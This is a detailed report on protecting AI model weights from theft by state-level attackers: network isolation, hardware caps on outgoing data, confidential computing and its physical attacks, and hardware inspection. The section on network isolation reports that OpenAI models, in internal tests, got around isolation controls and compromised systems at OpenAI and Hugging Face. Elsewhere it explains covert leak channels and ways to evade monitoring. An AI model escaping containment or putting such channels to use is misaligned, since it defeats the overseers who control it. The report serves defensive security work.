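An AI lab protecting its own building has an easier job in other ways. It can install filters and vibration mounts during construction and search any rack whenever it likes. The attacker doesn't own the site, so they need a corrupt supplier, an insider or hostile software to get started.

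Filters, air gaps between racks, breaks in the cooling water and optical conversion work the same way whatever the attacker's motives. So does jamming, though MIRI doesn't address its legality. Inspections are still worthwhile because they can find a device before anyone uses it. MIRI values keeping the sensors' sensitivity secret as a deterrent, but this does little against someone who doesn't fear exposure. Sensors help only if the response is fast enough to limit the loss.

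MIRI accepts leaks of several kilobits per second because that is too slow for the secret training runs it wants to prevent, and because copying even a mid-sized model at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. This tolerance is the part of MIRI's work that carries over worst to protecting other secrets, because many of them are much smaller than a model. Some research methods take tens of thousands of lines of code, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the most valuable are not necessarily the largest.

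| Secret | Approximate size | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.05 seconds |
| Research idea in a few sentences | 500 bytes | 0.8 seconds |
| 30,000 lines of training code | 1.2 megabytes | 32 minutes |
| 10 million words of model output, for training an imitation | 60 megabytes | 27 hours |

The limit also seems to apply to each rack or eight-rack unit, not to the whole site. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with 72 in each rack, would have about 174 eight-rack units. If each unit leaked 5 kilobits per second, the total would be 870 kilobits per second, enough to leak three terabytes of weights in less than a year. A lab would also need a limit for the whole building.

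There is little evidence that the design would stop this kind of thief. The design is based on a three-week survey of published research, and MIRI says somebody should build a prototype and attack it. Most of the survey's rates come from separate experiments in clean conditions, so nobody knows how the channels or the defenses would behave together around a running rack.

Even a much lower limit wouldn't protect encryption keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a related design for monitoring data centers, estimates that errors and hardware failures could let about 1 kilobit per day past its monitors. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about six hours. Replacing the key wouldn't help if the thief had already copied the encrypted weights, because the old key would still decrypt that copy. A lab therefore has to keep keys where hostile software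 can't read them, and keep research notes off the machines that hold the weights.

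## Network isolation and limits on outgoing data

The quickest way to steal a model is over the network. A single 400-gigabit link, an ordinary speed inside an AI data center, could carry a terabyte of weights out in 20 seconds. Shielding and filters therefore give little protection until a lab has secured its network cables. Thiergart and colleagues first disconnect the lab's most sensitive network from the outside world, then limit how fast data can leave the part of it that holds the weights.

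The first step is an air gap. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for national defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. Viggh and Tsagaratos are mainly worried about customers whose questions pass through another company's cloud. The SL5 draft applies the same measure to the model's developer.

### A network inside a network

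The lab develops, trains and uses its covered models in the outer layer, which the draft calls the SL5 Network. This layer contains no machines that the public can reach. It can include several data centers as well as offices in other cities. Cables between sites cross ground that the lab doesn't control, and there the air gap depends on encryption rather than physical separation.

The Weight Enclaves are inside this network. They hold the covered models and the machines that have to read the weights for training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's internal workings. Everything else runs outside the enclaves, including models that the lab considers less dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too, but they use the term loosely, because each enclave has a controlled boundary through which staff can send in code and questions and get answers back.

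Machines inside an enclave run only programs on an approved list. Developers must test and cryptographically sign each program before installing it. The signature proves that the code is the version somebody approved, but not that it is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to fool AI code reviewers, so a lab that relied on them could sign a backdoor.

Research would be very slow if every experiment needed this treatment. The draft therefore lets covered models write and run experiments without full human review, on confined machines with few privileges in the outer network. For example, a researcher might send a question to a covered model in the enclave and get back a plan. AI agents then write and run the code in the outer network, and the results go back into the enclave. Only code that has to access the weights goes through testing and signing.

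This arrangement puts the least trusted code next to the most valuable machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that in July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A lab should therefore assume that some experiments will escape their confined machines and build the enclave boundary to withstand an attack from inside the outer network.

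### Two encryptors between sites

An inline network encryptor is a box that encrypts everything passing through it. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryptors from different manufacturers, in a row, on each connection between sites. The first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result. A spy who knows of a secret flaw in one product would still have to break the other's encryption. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two".

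If a spy had a 10 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in each of the two boxes, and those chances were independent, the chance of getting through both would be 1 percent. The chances may not be independent, because two manufacturers can buy the same chip or use the same software library. The draft only calls for different manufacturers, so a careful buyer would also check whether the boxes share components.

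The encryptors have to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption hardware. Government agencies and their contractors can get equipment that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs use it if the government cooperates. They are unsure whether even several encryptors can make any long-distance link secure enough against a leading state.

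Reliability is another open question. The boxes should stop all traffic when they fail, because letting it through unencrypted would be worse. With two boxes in series, a failure of either one cuts the link, so outages would be roughly twice as common as with one unless the lab built a spare route.

Encryption also doesn't hide how much data is flowing. A hostile program could signal to someone tapping the cable by making traffic rise and fall. Sending data at a constant rate, with filler when there is no real data to send, would prevent this.

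### Holding and screening incoming data

An isolated lab still needs training data, software and research papers from outside. In the draft, this incoming data goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors there look for poisoned training data, text meant to make a model ignore its rules, and malicious code. The detectors have to cover images, audio and video as well as text. Data can move inside if it passes and stays in quarantine if it fails.

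The draft does not specify how approved data crosses the gap. One option is a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. An ordinary connection would be a poor choice because even a download sends acknowledgments back, which a spy could use to send data out.

People review what the detectors flag or can't classify. The draft's summary seems to require human review of all incoming data, but its detailed rules don't, and reviewing everything in a large training set would be impossible. If a lab brings in 10 billion documents and the detectors flag one in 10,000, people would have a million documents to check, which would take about eight person-years at a minute each. The draft lets labs check a sample instead.

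Labs also have to record which detector version screened which data, so that they can rescan the data when detectors improve. Rescanning helps if the data has not yet been used for training. If a model has already trained on a poisoned document, the lab learns of the problem but still has to find out how the document affected the model, and perhaps retrain it.

### A speed limit in hardware

A Weight Enclave has to send answers out, and any link that carries answers can also carry weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose making the outgoing link too slow to carry a whole model in any useful time. Hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who takes over every computer in the enclave still can't raise it.

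Most defenses against theft depend on detecting it. A monitor may miss model weights that a thief has encrypted or disguised as ordinary text, but a slow link limits how much data can leave, whatever the data looks like, so it can work even if nobody notices the intruder.

The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second and about 25 years at 10 kilobits per second.

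A model's answers are much smaller. Models produce text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and 17 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of about 131,000. A link of 1 megabit per second can therefore carry about 59,000 tokens a second, or more than 5 billion a day.

| Outgoing limit | Tokens per second | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits per second | 590 | 25 years |
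| 100 kilobits per second | 5,900 | 2.5 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 59,000 | 93 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 590,000 | 9 days |
| 170 megabits per second | 10 million | 13 hours |

As the last row shows, a company with many customers that serves 10 million tokens a second needs a link fast enough to send the weights out overnight, which is a problem. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes covered models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that a lab needs other controls if they aren't.

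Internal use can also run into the limit on outgoing data. If 100,000 AI agents each produced 50 tokens a second, sending out every token would take 85 megabits per second, enough for a thief to copy the model in 26 hours. Most of those tokens may be intermediate reasoning that nobody outside needs, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before the answer leaves the enclave. If it made up 90 percent of the tokens, the link could be a tenth as fast, and copying the model would take 11 days. They also suggest combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out.

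The draft sets no figure for the cap and leaves each lab to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. RAND's SL5 attacker can work for years, so a cap of 1 megabit per second would only give the lab time to find an intruder, and would not stop one who stayed hidden for four months. To protect a 1-terabyte model for five years even if the lab never detected the intruder, the cap would have to be about 50 kilobits per second, or 3,000 tokens a second. That might be enough for a few hundred researchers reading answers, but not for a large fleet of agents.

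A thief would probably get less than the full speed, because taking the whole link would block everyone else's answers and somebody would complain. A thief using a tenth of a 1-megabit link would need two and a half years. That is useful extra protection, but a lab shouldn't count on it when setting the limit, because traffic may be light at night, leaving more of the link free for the thief.

### Compression and partial theft

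Weights look almost random, so ordinary file compression doesn't shrink them much. Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 would halve the copying time, from 93 days to about 46, but would reduce the model's quality somewhat. A lab should base its outgoing data limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

Compression can help the defender more. Text is predictable, so a program that guesses the next token well can store each token in far fewer than 17 bits. If the average fell to 4 bits, the same 59,000 tokens a second would fit through a 235 kilobit-per-second link, and copying the weights through it would take more than a year.

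Half of a model's weights would probably be of little use on their own, but a thief who already had an earlier version might need only the changes. A leak of an old model can therefore make its successors easier to steal. Some fine-tuning methods, for example, leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. An add-on 1 percent of the size of a 1-terabyte model would take 22 hours to copy at 1 megabit per second.

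The cap does not protect small secrets such as encryption keys and research methods, so a lab depends on the outer air gap, its staff rules and its other security measures to protect them.

### Counting every exit

The draft sets the limit on outgoing data for each Weight Enclave, but a lab may keep the same model in several enclaves. With ten enclaves, each on a 1-megabit-per-second link, a thief inside all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in about nine days. A lab also needs a limit on the total outgoing data for each model.

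Splitting up the traffic still helps, because a thief would have to break into more places to steal the weights as quickly. A company that needed 170 megabits per second could divide it among 100 enclaves. A thief who compromised one enclave would then need 54 days to copy out the weights, instead of 13 hours. However, the company would have to keep and protect 100 copies of the weights.

The limit on an enclave's outgoing data has to cover the logs that security teams need and the temperature readings and error reports that engineers need, as well as the model's answers. Hidden channels add to the data that can leave. By the previous section's estimate, they could carry 870 kilobits per second out of a large cluster with MIRI's defenses. That would nearly double the capacity of a 1-megabit link and cut the copying time from 93 days to about 50.

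Even a well-enforced cap on bits can miss information carried by the timing of messages. A short pause between messages could stand for a 0 and a long pause for a 1. Sending messages on a fixed schedule would prevent this.

### Drives carried by hand

Anything too large for the capped link travels on encrypted drives. A 20-terabyte drive that spends five hours in a car moves data at an average of nearly 9 gigabits per second, about 9,000 times the speed of a 1-megabit-per-second link. One unauthorized trip could remove as much data as a thief could send over the link in months. The cap doesn't protect against data being stolen on a drive, so the lab has to rely on encryption, the two-person rule and a record of where each drive is.

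Encryption protects the data on a drive only if the key stays secret, and a key is small enough to leak without exceeding the limit on outgoing data. The key should never travel with the drive. It should stay inside hardware at the sending and receiving sites that never reveals it. Labs should also track drives that are supposed to be empty, because a broken drive on its way to the manufacturer can hold as much data as one on an approved trip.

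### What labs already do

Anthropic has said the most about limiting outgoing data. In May 2025, along with its Claude Opus 4 model, it introduced limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as "preliminary". Anthropic considered most of its other new measures established good practice but called these limits more unusual and experimental.

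Under the 2025 limits, unusually heavy traffic would alert Anthropic to a possible theft, which it could then block. The company hoped to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its systems would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before being noticed. It reported that setting limits had already helped by forcing its engineers to find out what data was leaving and why. It also said that it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks and that the limits were a step in that direction.

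The limits were still in use in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Its rules also stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, which matters because a copy inside the same cloud might never cross the monitored link. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, lists the limits among ten main controls. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have known gaps.

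Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) added that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, as part of a hardening effort that began in April. A lab needs both default blocking and a cap on the speed of outgoing data, because blocking stops a program from contacting an unapproved address, but an approved connection can still carry stolen data.

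OpenAI has built more controls to isolate risky or untrusted work from the internet. It designed them so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Its August account does not mention a limit on outgoing bandwidth.

These measures fall short of the SL5 design. Anthropic describes its limits as network-level restrictions, not fixed hardware, and does not appear to have published the speed they allow. The limits belong to a security program that does not aim to stop state attackers who target the company specifically. A company that serves the public from the weights it is protecting also needs fast outgoing links. Anthropic uses its limits to make detection more useful, whereas the SL5 task force intends its limits to work when detection fails.

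### Very narrow gateways

Some SL5 researchers are considering much slower links. In January 2026, the Hacker News user luiscosio, apparently Luis Cosio of the task force, wrote that the group was prototyping ideas for "air-gapped or very low-bandwidth inference gateways". People would communicate with a model through a serial cable, light or sound, under close monitoring. He described this as a way to think about using far more capable models and said it was not practical for today's.

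A forum comment is weak evidence, and "prototyping ideas" could mean anything from sketches to working equipment. The comment does fit the task force's plans, which the Institute for Security and Technology says include working prototypes of new security measures. The task force does not appear to have published a gateway design or any measurements.

Such a gateway could probably be quite usable for a small group. A serial cable at 9,600 bits per second, a common speed for old computer terminals, carries about 7,700 bits of data a second after framing. That is about 450 tokens a second, far more than one person can read. Copying a terabyte of weights at that rate would take 33 years. The receiver would have to fix the speed, because software in the enclave could otherwise set its own end of the cable to run faster.

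Slow links are also easy to record in full. At 10 kilobits per second, a year of output is about 39 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Investigators could then search everything the model had ever sent, though they would still have trouble recognizing a hidden message.

Sending data by sound would be difficult under the current draft, which bans microphones from Red Zones, though a sealed box containing only a speaker and a microphone might qualify for an exception. Light seems simpler, because a lamp on one side and a sensor on the other can send data in only one direction, and an inspector can see that no wire connects them.

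### Copying a model through its answers

Another user in the same discussion objected that guarding the weights was futile, since attackers can always learn from a model's answers. Training an imitation on many of a model's answers is called distillation. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one illicit case that involved its most capable class of models.

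Limiting the speed of outgoing data offers little protection against distillation attacks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model at high-risk tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript were 20,000 tokens long, all 10,000 could be sent over a 1-megabit-per-second link in under an hour. They would take only four days at 10 kilobits per second, a speed at which the model's weights would take 25 years.

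The objection is right about a model that anyone can pay to use, but it is weaker for the SL5 draft's main use case, a model that works inside the lab. The model's answers leave the Weight Enclave but stay in the outer network, which has no connection to the internet. An outsider can't open an account and ask questions, so they would need an insider, a hidden channel or a way through the encrypted links.

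Guarding the weights is still worthwhile even if some of the model's abilities leak through its answers. Stolen weights immediately give the thief everything the model can do, whereas an imitation takes time and computing power to train and learns only what the collected answers show.

Labs can make a model's answers less useful for training an imitation. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic replaces the model's private reasoning with a summary and has a smaller model paraphrase the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that the main model writes between tool uses. Anthropic tested these changes by training other models on real transcripts with and without them. The changes clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time of the August report, the protections covered only Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust"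 against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Removing a model's reasoning from its output before the answer leaves the enclave would help an SL5 lab in two ways. It saves bandwidth, which allows a lower cap on outgoing data, and it withholds the part of the output that an imitator probably wants most. But it doesn't make stealing the weights less attractive. ai.rud.is notes Anthropic's argument that closing off other ways to get a model's abilities gives attackers more reason to go after the weights.

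## Protecting and inspecting the chips and servers

A slow network link can't protect a model's weights from someone who opens a server. The weights can stay encrypted in storage and while they travel over cables, but an accelerator has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, says methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI models.

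Chips and servers need protection beyond guards at the door, because many people and programs have legitimate access to them. Technicians replace failed parts, and suppliers handle every component before it arrives. The host (a server's main processor and operating system) loads the accelerator's programs and moves its data, so hostile software on the host could try to copy the accelerator's memory.

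Confidential computing is supposed to block the host's access to protected code and data. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, that the rest of the machine can't read or debug. It also produces an attestation, a signed proof of the enclave's identity and code.

### How weights travel through a confidential system

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) worked out with Anthropic how a company could run a model this way. The company encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary storage. A separate service controls the key.

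When a server starts, its hardware computes fingerprints of the software it loads. The enclave sends the key service an attestation containing the fingerprints and a new public key, whose matching private key never leaves the enclave. The key service checks that genuine hardware signed the attestation and that the fingerprints match an approved program. It then encrypts the weight key so that only this enclave can read it, and the enclave uses the weight key to decrypt the weights.

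Ideally, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights, and the host passes along data it can't read. Some systems instead decrypt the weights in an enclave on the host's processor and encrypt them again for the accelerator. This leaves the weights readable in both the enclave and the accelerator, and attacks on the host's memory have turned out to be cheap.

The paper doesn't cover the links between accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on these links and want the chips to verify each other without relying on the host. When an answer is ready, the accelerator has to encrypt it before the host can read that part of its memory again.

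A thief might find it easier to attack the key service than the chips. Someone who took over an administrator's cloud account could change the rules to let themselves decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as ruling out an outside key service, so the enclave would have to generate and keep the key itself. For systems that do use an outside service, they suggest keeping it offline except when a server needs to load weights. The company also has to remove old programs from the approved list, because an attacker could start an outdated version with a known flaw and receive the key.

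An attestation shows that an approved program is running, but the program could still leak the weights. Auditors can read its source code, though a compromised build system could add a backdoor while turning that code into the finished program. One solution is a build process that produces an identical program every time, so several parties can build it separately and compare their copies.

Confidential computing doesn't stop sabotage either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever controls the host can still shut down the work at any time.

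### SL5 requirements and current accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host or has physical access to the chip. Nvidia's products meet some of these requirements.

| SL5 requirement | Nvidia hardware |
|---|---|
| Memory the host can't read, with the accelerator in control | Blocks the host, but relies on an enclave on the main processor |
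| Encrypted links between accelerators | Missing on the H100; present on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Firmware signed by the manufacturer | Present |
| Accelerator checks the signature on all code it runs | Blackwell relies on the main processor's enclave |
| Attestation from a hardware identity | Present, but usually combined with the main processor's attestation |
| Tamper protection wherever data is readable | Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

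Protection has improved most on the links between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the links between H100s as unprotected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the links are encrypted on the later Blackwell chips, and that the GPU releases its session keys only after both it and the Intel processor beside it have passed attestation.

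Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that it does, while *CloakLM* (2026) says that the weights are stored there unencrypted, behind access controls, because encryption would slow down every calculation. Either way, the memory is in the same package as the chip, so an attacker would have to open the package to probe it. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. However, an SL5 attacker could afford to ruin many chips while practicing.

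The SL5 draft's comparison doesn't go beyond Blackwell. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* covered in June 2026, combines 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and their links into one protected system. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98 percent of the speed of an unprotected system. The single protected system is an advance for models that fit in one rack, but a large training run also needs protected links between racks. The main processors are still inside the protected system, so Vera Rubin probably doesn't give the accelerators the independence that SL5 calls for.

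Buyers also have trouble checking how well the protection works. Gu and colleagues had to piece together the H100's design from patents, published code and intercepted messages, because Nvidia has released few details. The SL5 draft tells labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

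Even with signatures, an attacker might combine approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the main processor. Alternatively, a lab could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify those. It is unclear whether either approach is practical for training and research.

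The other weakness is the manufacturer's signing key. Anyone who stole it could sign malicious firmware that every customer's chips would accept. Requiring a second signature from the lab would help, but the manufacturer would have to build that check into the chip.

Tamper protection would cover the calculating cores and the memory, since both handle readable data. The draft does not specify the mechanism but mentions erasing sensitive data when a sensor detects tampering. Erasure suits model weights fairly well because the lab has other copies and can reload them after a false alarm. During training, a false alarm could erase the work done since the last saved copy, so the sensors would need to be reliable.

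### Cheap physical attacks

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated confidential computing on server processors by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven used one in an attack called Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) followed an earlier interposer attack, WireTap, and worked on servers with newer DDR5 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) then showed that an interposer can also tamper with DDR5 memory.

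| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under 50 euros | Extracted protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel signing key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Forged Intel attestations and, in the default mode, read another customer's memory |

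Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The new prices do not include the researchers' expertise, but the DDRop team has published its designs, which makes the attack easier to repeat.

The attacks succeeded because chip designers made compromises to encrypt large amounts of memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an eavesdropper can recognize repeated values, which Chuang and colleagues exploited. The processor also can't detect when it is reading an old encrypted copy instead of the latest data, and De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to make processors accept outdated data.

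For an AI lab, the most worrying result is that attestations can be forged. Chuang and colleagues ran AI software with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a GPU in another computer. A key service that accepted such an attestation would send the weight key to an impostor.

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix this on existing processors. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the memory encryption by updating the microcode, a processor's built-in instructions. AMD also considers the attacks out of scope and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

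The vendors' position is reasonable, since they designed these products for guarded data centers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer, explains that AMD's security model assumes that whoever houses a running machine won't attack it physically. But this means a lab can't rely on confidential computing to protect it from its own technicians, and that protection is one of the main reasons to want confidential computing at SL5.

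*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centers make the attacks harder. A spy would have to get the interposer past the guards and install it in front of an escort. But according to the Ritual employee's essay, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board can be installed in minutes, after which software carries out the rest of the attack. Replacing a memory module is an ordinary repair, so an escort might not notice anything wrong. A supplier could also have altered the module before it arrived.

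A lab can reduce the damage by decrypting weights only in the accelerator, which keeps the weights and their keys out of the host's memory. It can restrict the key service to individual processors known to be in the lab's own building, which Chuang and colleagues also suggest, and it can inspect every memory module before a technician installs it. A lasting fix requires new processors with better memory encryption.

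Confidential computing has software flaws too. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's enclaves that can read protected memory or forge attestations without physical access. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

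### Inspecting hardware on arrival and later

Inspectors can start with serial numbers, packaging and the weight of each server, then open the case and look for parts that don't belong. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis before critical hardware goes into use, and periodically afterward.

An X-ray can reveal an extra chip on a circuit board or inside a connector, but it is much less useful for finding a small change inside a processor with billions of transistors. To look for such a change, specialists have to remove the chip's layers one by one and photograph them. This destroys the chip, so even if it was clean, the lab has to run a different one that hasn't been inspected this way.

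Comparing each part with a known-good example makes inspection faster. Software can compare X-ray images, and testers can check whether two boards draw the same power and respond to signals the same way. The lab first has to find an example it can trust, because if a spy altered the design at the factory, every part from that factory would have the same alteration. Manufacturers also change capacitors and other minor components partway through production, so many differences will not be signs of tampering.

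Buying the reference part through a different distributor would help against tampering in transit, but tampering at the factory is harder to address. Thiergart and colleagues want chipmakers to protect design and manufacturing too, because a backdoor built into the silicon could bypass every other defense. The US government's Trusted Foundry program could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they are working on government contracts.

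Tamper-evident seals protect a server after its inspection. A good seal has a random pattern that is hard to copy, such as glitter in clear varnish. Inspectors photograph the seal and later compare it with the photograph. Seals are easy enough to check on every server, but technicians break them whenever they make a repair. A cluster with one failure an hour would need nearly 8,800 new seals and photographs a year. Someone would also have to check after each repair that the technician hadn't left anything inside the case.

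### What random checks can find

Thorough inspections are expensive, so a lab might inspect only a random sample. The chance of finding at least one altered server is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the fraction of altered servers and n is the number inspected. The formula multiplies the chances that each inspected server is clean, then subtracts the product from 1. It assumes that inspection always detects an altered server and that the sample is small compared with the whole group.

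Suppose a lab has 10,000 servers. A careless or ambitious attacker might have altered 500 of them (5 percent) at the factory, while a careful one might have altered only one.

| Servers inspected | Chance of finding one if 500 are altered | Chance if only one is altered |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 300 | More than 99.9% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | About 10% |

The lab would have to inspect 9,500 servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding the single altered one. If inspectors instead picked 100 servers at random every month, they would have an 11 percent chance of finding it within a year and a 45 percent chance within five years. Inspecting every server once in rotation would be better, but at 100 a month it would take more than eight years.

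The odds of detection fall further if inspectors can miss an altered server when they check it. If they recognize one only half the time, they need to check 119 servers instead of 59 to have a 95 percent chance of catching the attacker who altered 500.

Random sampling works for the SL5 draft's acceptance tests, since a missing security feature would probably affect every chip of the same model, but it isn't a reliable way to find an implant targeted at particular servers. To find one, a lab needs to check every server quickly and take apart any that look suspicious. X-raying 10,000 servers would be a lot of work but feasible. At ten minutes each, it would take about 1,700 hours, or two months for five machines running 40 hours a week.

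The lab can also make a single implant less useful to an attacker. If the lab spreads a model across many servers, it could give each server a key for only its own part of the weights. Assigning servers to jobs at random after delivery would stop a supplier from choosing which machine ended up in a Weight Enclave.

### Purpose-built hardware and outside verification

Some experts want a separate device to protect the weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A tamper-proof "secure weight module", which would be specialized hardware designed to protect weights from theft and misuse, ranked eighth in importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth. The module's high ranking doesn't show that anyone knows how to build it.

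A separate module could hardly resupply the weights fast enough for every calculation, because an H100 can read more than 3 terabytes a second from its own memory. The module could send them once, but the accelerator would then hold a readable copy and need the same protection. A module that never released the weights would have to do the calculations itself, which would make it an accelerator in a tamper-proof case. A simpler module could hold only the decryption keys. Banks already use devices like that, and they are much easier to build, but they don't protect the weights after decryption.

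Attestation could also let outsiders check what a data center is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestations from all of a site's chips with tamper-evident cameras and access records that third parties can examine. A lab could then prove to a regulator that it was following its security rules, or show another country what kind of model it was running without revealing the weights. Aarne says this still needs research and precise standards.

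The physical attacks are a bigger problem for this proposal than for a lab guarding its own building. As in MIRI's design, the owner is the suspect and can open any server without breaking in. Outsiders could therefore trust the attestations only if they trusted the cameras and seals. The SL5 draft bans cameras in Red Zones, so the proposal would need either an exception or cameras that watch the entrances from outside.

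An ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is or who controls it. Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let a data center operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual employee's essay, the system is optional and Intel had not yet released the tools for it. The signed statement would help a lab that rents servers from a company it trusts, but it would do little for a foreign inspector, who would be relying on the word of the operator under inspection.

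## A facility that only runs finished models

AI research is hard to secure because researchers rewrite their code every day, bring in new data and try new hardware. In August 2026, RAND proposed a secure inference data center (SIDC) that would run trained models at SL5 and do nothing else. Its software would stay fixed, and few people would need to go inside.

An SIDC would protect a model's weights, the algorithms on its own machines, and its users' questions and answers. It would leave most research secrets to other defenses because, as RAND notes in its study of research methods, those secrets are more spread out than the weights.

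### Starting from the losses

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts from the losses a data center must avoid, whereas security teams often list the threats they know about and add a control against each one. Comer works at RAND, and Comer and Young's slides from March describe a design much like the SIDC. Starting from losses suits SL5 because it is easier to list what the attacker would want than how they might attack. The attacker's expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, so any list of threats will be incomplete.

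Comer and Young adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use to prevent accidents. They began with the steps a data center has to perform and a generic layout, then removed every step and feature the job didn't need. They defined how each remaining controller should behave and the constraints on it, then repeated the process in more detail.

Remote login is a good candidate for removal. Ordinary data centers need it so that administrators can fix and update machines, but attackers also use it to get in. If its software never changes, an SIDC can remove remote login instead of having to guard it.

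RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit", meaning that engineers carry the requirements down to the hardware. Suppose the goal is to keep a foreign state from getting the weights. The accelerators have to read the weights, so one requirement might be that their part of the building can send out only a limited number of bits for each approved request. Engineers can implement that with a circuit that counts the outgoing bits and shuts off the link at the limit.

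Comer and Young settled five main questions. The decisions below are theirs, and the benefits are inferences.

| Topic | Decision | Likely security benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent service | Time to check answers, and regular shutdowns for inspection |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No remote updates or logins to hijack |
| Equipment | Custom and special-purpose | Fewer unused features with hidden flaws |
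| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to bring in altered parts |
| People | As few as possible on site | Fewer insiders to recruit |

"No networking" presumably means no ordinary two-way network, because questions still have to get in and answers have to get out.

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". They suggest that agreeing on strategy first can reduce two months of work to two days, although this requires subject experts and a facilitator. These are the planners' own impressions, and they are better evidence of how quickly a team can agree on a design than of how secure the design is.

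### Data diodes

RAND's design uses data diodes for its one-way links. A typical diode has a laser on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side and a single optical fiber between them. The receiving side has no laser, so even an attacker who controls every computer there can't send anything back through the link.

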